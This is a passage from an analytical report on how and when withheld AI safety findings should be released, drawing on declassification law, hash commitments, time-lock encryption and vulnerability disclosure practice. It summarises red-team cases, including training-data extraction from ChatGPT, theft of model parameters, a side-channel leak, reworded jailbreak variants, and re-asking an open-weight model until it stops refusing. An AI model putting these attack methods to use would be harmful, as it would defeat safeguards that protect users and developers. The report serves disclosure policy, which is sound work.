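If the report contains information from the CIA, the CIA may have to review it too. The National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, sends out requests for these reviews, called referrals, on its own schedule. If the CIA then doesn't decide within a year, its information in the report is declassified automatically. Agencies can also give up their right to a referral. ISOO (2026) reports that in June the State Department waived referral of most information dated 2006 or earlier, which should remove one review for many documents.

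Two kinds of record fall outside this schedule. The first is Restricted Data, which includes data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. It comes under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which sets no date for its release. The second is formerly Restricted Data about other countries' nuclear programmes, which comes under the executive order. Unless the Secretary of Energy decides otherwise, this information is released when comparable information about the US programme is released. If the NSA report explained how the model could help design a warhead, those pages might have no release date.

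Records without permanent historical value that are still classified after 25 years normally stay classified until the agency's scheduled date for destroying them. If someone had filed a test report as routine, the agency could therefore destroy it without the public ever seeing it.

### Why automatic release needs reviewers

Under the order, permanent records lose their classification at 25 years "whether or not the records have been reviewed". Agencies have a strong reason to review them first, because if they missed a source's name, no exemption would be in place to protect it. Reviewers therefore look for exempt material and for other agencies' information before the deadline. In fiscal 2024 the government had the equivalent of 390 full-time staff working on automatic declassification, out of 1,384 whose main duty was declassification.

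In fiscal 2015, agencies examined 87.2 million pages in automatic, systematic and discretionary reviews and declassified 36.8 million, or 42%. The data section of ISOO's 2024 report gives no comparable page totals, so it is hard to tell how much has changed since. In 2024, 483 staff were assigned to roughly the same kinds of review. With the 2015 workload, each would have had to read about 180,000 pages a year, or more than 700 every working day.

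When President Obama created the National Declassification Center, he gave it until December 2013 to process a backlog of about 400 million pages of old records. After 18 months it had finished less than 5%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. By June 2013, with six months left, it had completely processed 118 million pages, about a third of a backlog then put at 357 million (infoDOCKET, *New from NARA National Declassification Center Issues Seventh Report*, 2013).

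The early results also suggest that much of the secrecy was unnecessary by then. The Center declassified and released 92% of the first 18 million pages it reviewed. The government-wide rate was 42% in 2015, but the two figures cover different records, so they cannot show a trend. Casepoint's *Federal Declassification Push*, a software vendor's article, reports that the Center released close to 1.5 million pages in the first three quarters of 2025.

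Public interest does not guarantee early release either. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, drew attention to records of the September 11 attacks, some of which were nearing their 25-year deadline. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) singled out a 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings and 17 interview transcripts, all still classified although the commission that investigated the attacks had wanted them released. The board blamed wider failings in the declassification system and called for modern tools and more resources.

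Software may reduce the need for human readers. State Department officials told the board in 2024 that they had too many diplomatic cables for people to keep reviewing. By June of that year, the department had reviewed 450,000 cables with the help of AI. ISOO's account does not give an error rate, which matters because an agency cannot take back a secret it has released by mistake.

### Requests for review and the appeals panel

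Members of the public can generally ask an agency to reconsider a document's classification before its deadline, through a procedure called mandatory declassification review. They must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. The agency can decline if it reviewed the document in the past two years. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA accept these requests only from US citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign AI researcher could not use the procedure to obtain the example report. An agency can also refuse to say whether a document exists if its existence is secret.

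The agency has a year to make an initial decision and another 180 days to answer an internal appeal (ISOO, 2026). If it refuses or misses either deadline, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which has members from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council staff. The CIA can add a temporary member for cases about its own information. This takes the appeal outside the agency that withheld the document but keeps it within the government. The panel's rulings are binding unless the president overturns them.

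In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 documents in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 classified. So for 26 of the 33 documents, or 79%, officials from several security agencies agreed that at least part no longer needed protection. That rate can't be applied to all government secrets, because people appeal when they expect to win, and the documents are usually old. The panel also may not have overturned a considered refusal each time, because many appeals arrive after an agency has failed to answer.

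The bigger problem is delay. The panel received 34 new appeals that year, decided 14 and closed another 44 because they did not qualify or the requester had withdrawn them. About 1,200 were still waiting. At that pace the backlog would shrink by 24 a year and take 50 years to clear. In August 2026 the panel still had more than 1,200 appeals waiting. ISOO announced that on 31 August the panel released 38 documents, dated 1950 to 1975, from the files of an assistant to former FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. Judging by its number, the appeal for those documents arrived in fiscal 2008.

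More than half of the appeals waiting before the panel (ISCAP) reached it because an agency missed a deadline. Under rules ISOO issued in August 2026, the panel can return such a case to the agency and allow it another year for an initial decision or another 180 days for an internal appeal. This may clear cases that need only a routine answer, but it also gives a second deadline to an agency that missed the first. Requesters get less leeway. ISCAP (2023) rejected an appeal over an FBI file because the requester had missed the 60-day window that opens when an agency fails to respond in time.

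The August rules also turn the panel's decisions into precedents. Agencies must now update their classification guides to match each ruling and apply it to similar requests. If they comply, one decision could release far more documents than the few in the original appeal.

### What the system adds to a software deadline

Project Zero decides for itself when to make an exception to its deadline, but a US agency that wants to keep information classified beyond 25 years must show that it fits a category set in advance, justify the exception in writing and give a new end date. A panel outside the agency can reject the exception. These rules would be useful for AI findings because a developer that extends its own deadline has an interest in the result. Fixed categories would also stop the developer from inventing a reason once a finding turned out to be embarrassing, although a broad category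 such as "security" would still allow many reasons for withholding it.

A right of appeal is worth little if a refusal stays in force for a decade or more while the appeal waits, as the panel's backlog shows. The rule for referrals works better in principle, because an agency that does not answer within a year loses its claim to secrecy, but a document stays secret when an agency ignores a request from the public. A release deadline for AI findings could follow the referral rule, so that a holder who missed the date for justifying an extension would have to publish. That would put pressure on slow institutions, but it could also release a finding that is still dangerous because someone forgot to request an extension.

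The order's time limits would not work well for AI safety findings. In 2016, ten years before the example report, nobody had built a GPT model. An evaluation released after ten years can help historians, but it comes too late for customers choosing a model or lawmakers deciding how to regulate one.

### Classified AI tests under the 2026 order

The NSA report is an invented example, but the government now has a formal process that could produce reports like it. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The NSA's director uses the process to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The process does not cover chemical weapons knowledge or harmful tendencies such as stating falsehoods.

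The order also asks officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to these models before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying a launch. The government would therefore often get its results shortly before a release, when a bad result would be most inconvenient for the developer.

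The order sets no date for releasing the results and doesn't require anyone to publish them. Officials are to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets the officials decide who sees what. The access arrangement also includes confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, so even unclassified results might stay private. The order gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court.

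The wording leaves unclear whether every assessment will be classified, because "classified" describes the testing process. The 2009 order applies to any assessment that is classified, so officials may not classify it to hide embarrassment and must set a date or event for its declassification. An official could tie declassification to the model's withdrawal or to a patch, which would create a release deadline for a government AI finding without any new law. An official who could not decide on a date or event would have to use the ten-year default. The order also requires agencies to review their classification guides periodically, and frequent enough reviews could lead to an earlier release.

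Classification could also affect what a developer says about its own model. If its employees received a classified assessment and summarised it in a safety report, they would have to mark that part as classified and could not publish it. They could still publish the company's own tests if those did not draw on the government's. A leak would not automatically declassify the assessment, so the company might be unable to discuss a result that was already public.

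Officials tied the June halt in publication at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the new Executive Order 14409, but that order contains no instruction to stop publishing. Under the 2009 order, when only a small part of a document is secret, officials are supposed to move that part into a classified addendum whenever feasible so that the rest can circulate.

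## Recording a withheld finding so that it cannot disappear

The public can't ask a US agency to declassify a document that nobody outside the agency has heard of. Similarly, if an AI developer sets a date for publishing a finding and lets the date pass, only people who already knew about the finding can complain.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding something but don't know what it is, and deep if they don't know that there is anything to ask about. He took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who used them for private dealings. An employee can ask what her boss said in a meeting about her performance only if she knows the meeting took place.

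Most secrets fall between deep and shallow, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they found out. The red-teaming report of October 2024 was a fairly shallow secret because journalists could find people who had attended the exercise and ask NIST where the report was. A jailbreak that one employee finds the week before a launch and mentions only to a manager is a much deeper secret.

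Pozen argues that freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits work poorly against deep secrets because users have to know roughly what to ask for. These tools may even encourage officials to hide a document's existence, since people can't request a document they don't know about. He prefers rules that make officials announce what type of action they have taken, and on what authority, while the details stay secret. Officials can still break such a rule without anyone noticing, but they would be breaking the law, which gives Congress and the courts firmer grounds to act if the breach is discovered.

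### Existence notices

An existence notice publicly states that a finding exists and when it is due for release, without revealing its content. Project Zero posts one about a week after reporting a flaw, giving the vendor, the affected product, the report date and the deadline. For example, its tracker lists a flaw in AMD's Radeon graphics products that it reported on 9 October 2026, with a deadline of 7 January 2027.

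Willis wanted Project Zero to shorten the time between a supplier's fix and the update that reaches a user's device. Keeping findings from being buried was not the main aim. If a chip maker fixes a driver, for instance, every phone maker that uses the chip has to add the fix to its own software. A phone maker that sees the notice can ask the chip maker about the coming fix.

Willis thinks the notices are safe because they contain no technical details, demonstration code or anything else that the team believes would materially help someone find the flaw. He also argues that people already expect complex software to have flaws, so one more should not alarm them. This is convincing for a single notice about a large product, but a group of notices can reveal more. The tracker shows that Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's image codecs, the software that reads and writes picture files, on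 25 August 2026. An attacker could use that to decide where to point a bug-finding model, although image software was already a fairly obvious target.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but objected that the notices could cause needless panic because they omit each flaw's severity. He added that Google is not a neutral party, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half the flaws then listed were in Google's own products.

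That reply is weaker now. Willis had conceded that the notices bring unwelcome attention, with little benefit, to vendors that have no other manufacturers waiting for their fixes. He accepted this partly because such vendors accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports. Apple seems to be one of these vendors, since it ships its own software on its own devices. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) listed 44 unfixed flaws whose deadlines had not yet passed, of which 33 were in Apple products and three in Google's. The team may simply have been studying Apple's software that autumn.

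A notice about an AI finding needs more careful wording, because one that read "Dangerous chemistry capability in model M, due 30 May" would itself be an attention hazard. A safer notice would give the developer's name, the date of the finding and its release date, but not the subject. Customers might then assume the worst, as Schneier feared, and a developer about to launch a model would have a strong reason to resist posting anything.

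Even with a complete list of notices, the holder can still change a finding before releasing it. A developer could give notice of a finding in March and publish a milder version in May, and outsiders would have no original to compare it with.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. With SHA3-512, the code is always 128 characters long. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one comma gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share a code, or to reconstruct a file from its code except by guessing the file and checking.

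Suppose an evaluator finishes a report on 1 March and plans to release it 90 days later, on 30 May. She runs the final file through the hash function and publishes the resulting code, which is called a hash commitment. Readers can't learn the content from the code, but she can no longer change the file without being caught. If her employer persuades her in April to replace "gave usable instructions" with "gave partial instructions", the file she publishes on 30 May will produce a different code from the one she posted in March.

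This only works if someone else has a copy of the code from March. If it appears only on the evaluator's website, she could replace it and claim that the new code had always been there. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) mention a simple solution in which an outside service signs the code together with the current time. The service never sees the file, but anyone who trusts the service knows that the file existed at that time. Posting the code to a mailing list that other people archive would serve much the same purpose.

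### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

The largest working example is a public ledger that Anthropic opened on 22 May 2026. It covers flaws that Claude models found in open-source software. It does not cover findings about Claude itself, such as jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, although Anthropic could use the same method for those.

For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic writes a document in a fixed format and publishes its SHA-3-512 hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the contents include an identifier, the software project, the version and location of the faulty code, the time of discovery, a description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. The document also records how severe Claude and an outside security firm judged the flaw to be. Anthropic enters "null" for anything unknown when it computes the hash. The format also fixes the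 order of the fields and forbids spaces between them, because a stray space would change the hash.

The document contains only a hash of the demonstration attack, so Anthropic can publish the document without revealing the attack and still prove later which attack it had in May. AI evaluators could do the same with a set of dangerous prompts.

Outsiders see more of each entry as disclosure proceeds. Project Zero's tracker reveals different things at each stage.

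| Stage | Anthropic's ledger | Project Zero's tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the software's makers know | Hash and commitment date | Nothing |
| After they know | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date | Vendor, product, report date and deadline |
| After disclosure | Also the identifier, project, type of flaw and, normally, the hashed document | Technical details |

The ledger addresses Schneier's complaint about severity, but it hides the project's name until disclosure, so users of the software can't press its makers for a fix. Anthropic also does not list a due date among the details the ledger shows, so readers have to work out when an entry should open. An AI developer's ledger would need to state the date, because otherwise a missed deadline would be hard to spot.

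Once Anthropic has disclosed a flaw, anyone can check its ledger entry. For a critical flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, a reader would open the flaw's page, download the document, compute its SHA-3-512 hash and compare it with the one in the entry. If the outside firm has since changed its severity rating, the page shows both the new rating and the one in the hashed document.

On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic (2026). The company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them. The other 2,262 entries are presumably flaws waiting to be reported and entries that Anthropic has withdrawn or marked as duplicates. When the ledger opened, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), sent to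 a security mailing list the next day.

### Withdrawn entries and unreliable dates

Anthropic says it never removes a hash. If it withdraws an entry before disclosure, the hash and commitment date stay on the ledger with a line through them. It may do this because the finding was wrong, someone else had already reported the flaw, or an edit to the document produced a new hash and therefore a new entry. Entries marked as duplicates of another Anthropic finding also keep their hash and date. If Anthropic withdraws an entry after disclosure, the identifier stays too, along with the date and reason. The full report normally stays as well, but Anthropic can withhold the text in some cases.

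Readers can therefore see how many entries Anthropic has withdrawn, but if it withdrew an entry before disclosure, they can't see what the document said or which of the reasons applied. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 withdrawn entries among 2,736 around September, compared with 202 fixed flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Most of the withdrawals may well be honest corrections, since Anthropic was handling thousands of machine-generated reports. But on an AI developer's ledger, the same rule would let the developer withdraw an embarrassing finding as a mistake and never disclose it. To prevent this, the developer would have to disclose withdrawn entries on their original date, or an outsider would have to read them first.

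The dates on the ledger are also less useful than they look. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Garrity found that by about September the company had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and that the reveal date for a finding did not always match the day the finding appeared. Anthropic now publishes a checksum, a hash of all the data behind the page, with each version. Someone who saved an old checksum could prove that Anthropic had later altered that version. An outside timestamp on each version would give readers better evidence of when an entry first existed than the company's records do.

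Garrity also found discrepancies in Anthropic's counts. The dashboard counted 421 flaws as patched, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The main ledger included 82 identifiers from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs), while Anthropic's separate list of them had 70. These discrepancies show that a hash protects the wording of each document but not the records kept about it. They are not evidence that Anthropic hid findings. In November three of Anthropic's published totals fell, and the company explained that it had found many duplicates and stopped counting them.

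### Adapting the ledger to an evaluation result

An evaluator could use the same design for a withheld AI finding. The document would give the model and its exact version, the test, the date, and whether the safeguards were on. It would also contain the result, the evaluator's interpretation, the reason for withholding the finding, and the release date. Transcripts and prompts could stay in separate files, with their hashes in the document. The public entry would start with the document's hash, the date, and the release date.

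A published hash can reveal an evaluation result if the result is very short, a problem that long vulnerability reports mostly avoid. If a developer publishes the hash of a file that contains only "threshold crossed: yes" or "threshold crossed: no", a reader can hash both versions, see which one matches, and learn the result the same day.

Adding a few more details to the file doesn't make it much harder to guess. If the reader knows the format, the model and the test, but not the score, from 0 to 200, or the date, within the past 90 days, there are 201 × 90 = 18,090 possible files. An ordinary laptop can hash them all in less than a second.

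The solution is to put a long random number in the file before hashing it. A 256-bit number gives about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each result, too many for anyone to try. On the release date, the developer publishes the number with the rest of the file so that readers can recompute the hash. To change its answer from "yes" to "no", the developer would need another number that gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one.

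Anthropic does not list a random number among the contents of its documents, and it probably doesn't need one, because an outsider would have to guess the exact wording of a technical description. A one-line evaluation result is easier to guess, so it does need a random number, which the developer then has to keep safe. If the developer deletes the number and the file, the hash stays on the ledger but nobody can use it to show what the finding was.

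### What a commitment cannot prove

A hash commitment does not show that the holder entered every finding. By 2 November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, about five for every entry on the ledger. People had not yet checked most of the candidates, and some will be false alarms, so the gap is not suspicious. But an outsider can't tell an unchecked candidate from a finding that someone chose to leave out.

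In June, Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger omitted a FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747. Anthropic had listed it by November. Outsiders could notice the omission only because Anthropic had already publicised the flaw elsewhere.

A hash also does not show that an entry is true. Garrity recalls that Claude Mythos, one of the models Anthropic uses for this work, produced five findings about curl, a program for transferring data, and that the project's maintainer confirmed only one as a vulnerability. All five could have had valid hashes. An AI developer could also commit to a doctored score or a page of random letters.

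A holder can commit to several answers at once. Before an important test result becomes public, a developer could enter one file containing "threshold crossed: yes" and another containing "threshold crossed: no", with different random numbers. It could later open whichever file suited it and withdraw the other as a mistake. Only a rule requiring holders to open every entry, including withdrawn ones, would expose this.

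Finally, the mathematics can't force the holder to open an entry. If the holder ignores the date, readers will have nothing to check the hash against, though they will at least know that the entry is overdue. Ten entries were already past Anthropic's 90-day limit when Garrity looked in June.

### Registering tests before anyone runs them

Evaluators could reduce selective recording of findings by announcing each test before they run it. Medical researchers register clinical trials for this reason. If a developer registers 40 tests of a model and publishes 31 results, outsiders can ask by name about the other nine, which they would otherwise not know about. Registration also exposes anyone who commits to opposite results for the same test, because each test should have only one result.

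Pozen was writing about governments, but his work supports the general approach. He argues that reporting rules reduce secrecy most when officials must give notice in advance and the rules specify in detail what to disclose. He also describes Sweden's system, in which government departments keep a public register of their documents. A department can refuse to release a document, but removing it from the register would leave a visible gap. Sweden exempts working drafts, and an AI register would need a similar exception, since otherwise every unfinished experiment would need an entry.

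Developers test models constantly while building them, often automatically, so a register of every run would be enormous. Pozen would handle this kind of problem by requiring more general information. A developer could register the main groups of tests it plans for each model before release, such as cyberattack skills or resistance to jailbreaks, and name the evaluator for each. Red teams don't know what they will find, but they can register the dates of an exercise, the systems they will attack and who will write the report.

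A developer could still run a test privately and register it only if it liked the result. Outsiders would have no way of knowing, but an employee might, and with a rule in place the employee could point to a specific breach instead of arguing that the company should have been more open. Registration also doesn't make the holder publish. People knew about the 2024 exercise from the beginning, and its report still hasn't appeared.

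### Leaving a copy with a third party

The holder could deposit a copy of the file with an outside custodian, who would publish it on the release date even if the holder refused to open the entry. The custodian could also check that the file matches the public hash and read it to make sure it isn't junk. Reading the file wouldn't prove that the test result was genuine, but a custodian with access to the transcripts could catch a crude fake.

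Giving dangerous findings to one organisation is risky because someone might steal them, the organisation might close, or a developer or government might persuade it to keep quiet. Rivest and colleagues describe how to spread the risk among several custodians. The holder encrypts the file and posts the encrypted version where anyone can copy it. It then splits the key into, say, five shares, one for each custodian, so that any three can rebuild it. Two dishonest custodians can't open the file early, and if two disappear, the other three can still open it on time.

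Splitting the key makes the custodians harder to pressure, particularly if they are in different countries. But they can't vouch for the file if none of them has read it. Rivest and colleagues acknowledge that the encrypted message could be junk even if the custodians can verify their shares of the key. One solution is for a trusted reader to inspect the file before the holder encrypts it, and for other organisations to hold the shares.

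Custodians can also delay the release if they decide that a finding is still too dangerous. This is valuable if a jailbreak still works on the release date, but it means that the decision depends on people, who might delay for bad reasons.

### Encryption that opens on a date

Timed-release encryption is meant to remove that dependence. The holder encrypts the file so that nobody can open it before a chosen time, and anyone can open it afterwards. Rivest and colleagues suggested two ways to do this.

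A time-lock puzzle takes a computer a known amount of work to solve. The solver starts with a number, squares it, divides by another number *n*, keeps the remainder, and repeats. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The person who makes the puzzle knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give *n*, and can use them to find the answer without doing every step.

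Suppose *n* = 7 × 11 = 77. The solver starts from 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker can skip these steps because she knows the primes. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. She can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. If the key to the file is 50, she publishes 50 + 16 = 66, and the solver has to find the 16 and subtract it to recover the key. A real puzzle uses trillions of squarings, and its primes are hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work them out from *n*.

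How long a time-lock puzzle lasts depends on the solver's computer, and computers keep getting faster. In 1999 MIT published a puzzle meant to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing (MIT CSAIL, *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, 2019). Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler report in *tlock* that a second solution, on specialised hardware, took two months, about 21 times faster. If a dangerous AI finding were locked this way, a well-funded attacker could read it long before the public. The public might never read it, since someone has to run a computer for the whole period.

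The other method relies on a group of organisations that publish a new secret at regular intervals. Gailly and colleagues built a working version on drand, a network whose members jointly release a new signature every 30 seconds. Each signature has a number, so anyone can calculate which one will appear at noon on 30 May. The holder encrypts the file using that number and the network's public key, then posts the encrypted file. At noon the members produce the signature, as they would have done anyway, and anyone can use it to decrypt the file. The members don't know that the file exists, so nobody can lobby them to withhold this one key.

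According to its website, drand is run by 15 independent organisations. The team offers a web tool for encrypting vulnerability reports, and drand's *Timelock Encryption* lists vulnerability disclosure among the uses. It also warns that if enough members colluded, they could produce future signatures and open every file early. A powerful quantum computer could do the same. If the network closed, its members would delete their keys, and files due to open after that would stay locked, perhaps for good.

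These risks seem tolerable for short deadlines. The larger problem is that once other people have copies of the encrypted file, the holder can't postpone the release, however dangerous the contents still are. If Project Zero had posted a time-locked report on the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown on the first day, with its usual 90-day deadline, anyone could have read the details 126 days before they came out. The holder could avoid this by keeping the encrypted file to itself, but then it could also delete the file and never release the finding.

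A holder could combine the two approaches and encrypt the file so that opening it needs both the drand signature and the custodians' key. Nobody could read the file early even if the custodians were careless, and the custodians could delay the release if the finding was still dangerous. But they could also delay it for bad reasons, such as giving in to pressure, and this is true of any arrangement that lets people stop a release.

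A time lock is therefore best for material that would be safe to publish on the set date whatever happens. The testers in the 2024 exercise could have time-locked their verdict on NIST's framework, and it would have opened on schedule even if the new administration objected. The 139 attacks would have needed a custodian who could check which still worked before release.

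## Choosing the release date: after mitigation, after a fixed delay, or both

A ledger entry, a custodian's instructions and a time lock all need a release date. The holder can release the finding when the problem is fixed, on a set date, or at whichever comes first.

### Three release rules

Start counting when the evaluator records the finding or reports it to the developer. Let *M* be the day of mitigation, *w* a waiting period after it, and *D* a fixed number of days. The release day *R* then follows from one of three rules:

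- Mitigation rule: *R* = *M* + *w*
- Fixed-date rule: *R* = *D*
- Earlier-date rule: *R* = min(*M* + *w*, *D*), meaning whichever comes first

Suppose *w* is 14 days and *D* is 90 days. If the developer fixes a jailbreak on day 20, release falls on day 34 under the mitigation and earlier-date rules, and on day 90 under the fixed-date rule. If the developer never fixes it, release falls on day 90 under the fixed-date and earlier-date rules, and never happens under the mitigation rule.

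Under the mitigation rule, a developer can delay publication indefinitely by replying that it is still working on the problem, because an evaluator who has promised to wait for a fix has set no date after which it can object.

The mitigation rule works even less well when a flaw affects many companies. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack on language models, which uses information a system gives off incidentally. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated messages. The researchers published in November. If they had promised to wait for every provider, they could not have published.

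Waiting for every provider to fix a flaw before releasing the finding is a poor plan, even when most of them cooperate. If each of 28 providers had a 90% chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all 28 would do so is only about 5%.

The fixed-date rule prevents stalling, but on day 90 the holder has to publish even if the jailbreak still works. It also keeps some findings secret longer than necessary. If the developer fixes a flaw on day 5, the public still waits another 85 days.

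The earlier-date rule shortens that wait, but the holder may still have to publish a live hazard on day 90. The rule also gives a developer that wants to avoid publicity a reason to delay the fix, since each day of delay, up to day 76, adds a day of secrecy. Project Zero's old 90+30 policy had a similar effect. Under the fixed-date rule, the developer gains nothing by waiting. The incentive to delay matters more when an AI developer reports on its own model, because the same company controls the fix and suffers the embarrassment.

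A holder could also wait for the later of the two dates. That would avoid publishing a flaw before it is fixed, but a developer could again delay publication forever by never fixing it.

### Two disclosures with a 90-day period

Researchers who study deployed models already use fixed delays. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends that researchers studying the security of language software contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publishing. Two earlier teams, both including researchers from Google, had given roughly this much notice.

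Milad Nasr noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely on 11 July 2023 while working on an unrelated paper, according to his team's account in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. By 31 July he and his colleagues understood that they could make it reproduce text from its training data, including a real email address and phone number. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft and 140 days after Nasr first noticed the behavior.

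OpenAI blocked the training data extraction attack in ChatGPT before publication. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when a reporter tried it. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that the attack still worked when its writer tried it on a version of the same model in Microsoft's Azure cloud. So on the day of publication, the flaw was fixed in ChatGPT but not in Azure.

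*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) described the team's attack method in full and included 100 of the longest passages they had recovered. As far as the researchers could tell, the attack worked on only one commercial model. The paper also covered several models that anyone could download, and the team sent drafts to their makers too.

The other disclosure concerned a trade secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a small part of the internal parameters of OpenAI's models by sending them ordinary queries. They had thought of the method in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and some others that might be.

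Google changed its service after the 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the team's blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Both companies restricted a combination of settings that the attack relied on. This made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible.

Carlini and colleagues published their paper that month. It gave the sizes of three models that OpenAI had since retired, but left out the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. Another group had found the same flaw at about the same time, and Carlini's team took this as a sign that attackers would probably find it too.

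These cases show that a 90-day period is workable for AI flaws, but neither team had to decide whether to publish a flaw that the developer had left open. Carlini and colleagues made sure that mitigations were in place before they published, so in effect they waited for the later of the two dates. OpenAI had also blocked the ChatGPT attack in time. The stakes were also fairly low, because the findings threatened privacy and commercial secrets and would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

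### What counts as mitigation

In both cases the developers blocked a particular attack without removing the weakness behind it. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes an exploit (the attack itself) from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A simple filter could stop the exploit, but the model would still have memorised parts of its training data, and someone else might find another way to extract them.

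Similarly, a jailbreak can return with different wording. A test of whether the developer has mitigated it should therefore include variants as well as the original input, but passing such a test doesn't show that every variant will fail. If a tester tries 100 variants after the fix and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate 100 attempts in a row would fail about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who tried another 100 variants would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The fix still makes the attacker's work harder, and a good developer would notice someone sending hundreds of similar failed attempts.

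The test also has to cover every way of reaching the model. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that people use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products, in several versions and modes. Developers told them they need to know the model, version, access route and user's location to fix a flaw. Most of the reporting systems they surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Companies also don't pass reports on to other developers by default, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four developers' models has to tell all four.

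Dangerous capabilities are harder to deal with, because safeguards block access to a capability without removing it. A developer that can count its filters as mitigation will regard most capability findings as mitigated on launch day, but if mitigation requires removing the knowledge from the model, it may never happen. A workable definition between these two is that outside testers, given a set amount of time and money, fail to get past the safeguards to the capability. Someone may still break the safeguards a month later, when the finding has already been published and can't be taken back.

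Once a developer releases a model's weights (the parameters that make it work), anyone can run a copy, and no fix will reach all the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that safeguards such as monitoring or banning users require control over access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and that testers got past this by asking again a few times. For such models *M* never arrives, so the mitigation rule would keep findings secret permanently. The 2025 advice to language-security researchers is to make a best effort to alert the makers of an open-weight model or the platforms that host it.

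A developer can train a harmful tendency out of one version of a model while older versions stay in use, and the tendency may return in the next version. Any claim that it is gone should therefore name the version. Findings about harmful tendencies are seldom dangerous to publish, so there is little reason to wait for a fix before releasing them.

For test material, mitigation means retiring the test. The evaluator decides when to do that, so it could keep the questions secret indefinitely by never retiring the test. Questions that would help someone build a weapon stay dangerous even after the test is retired.

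| Finding | What would count as mitigation | Who could confirm it | Rule that fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | The original and its variants fail on every product | The finder or an outside tester | Earlier date |
| Dangerous capability of a hosted model | Testers can't get past the safeguards, or the developer withdraws the model | Outside testers | Earlier date for the general result |
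| Flaw or capability of a model with public weights | None that reaches every copy | Nobody | Fixed date |
| Harmful tendency | Retraining or withdrawal of the named version | Anyone who repeats the test | Short fixed date |
| Ordinary test questions | Retirement of the test | The evaluator | Earlier date |

Under the mitigation rule, a company that decides for itself when it has fixed a flaw also controls the release date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe current practice. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before launch. In his experience, developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular report.

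The person who found the jailbreak is well placed to check the fix, because she knows how the attack works and which variants to try. She also wants to publish, so she may be slow to accept that the jailbreak is gone. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would grade jailbreaks, notify all the affected developers at once and publish how long each took to fix them. It could also retest the fixes.

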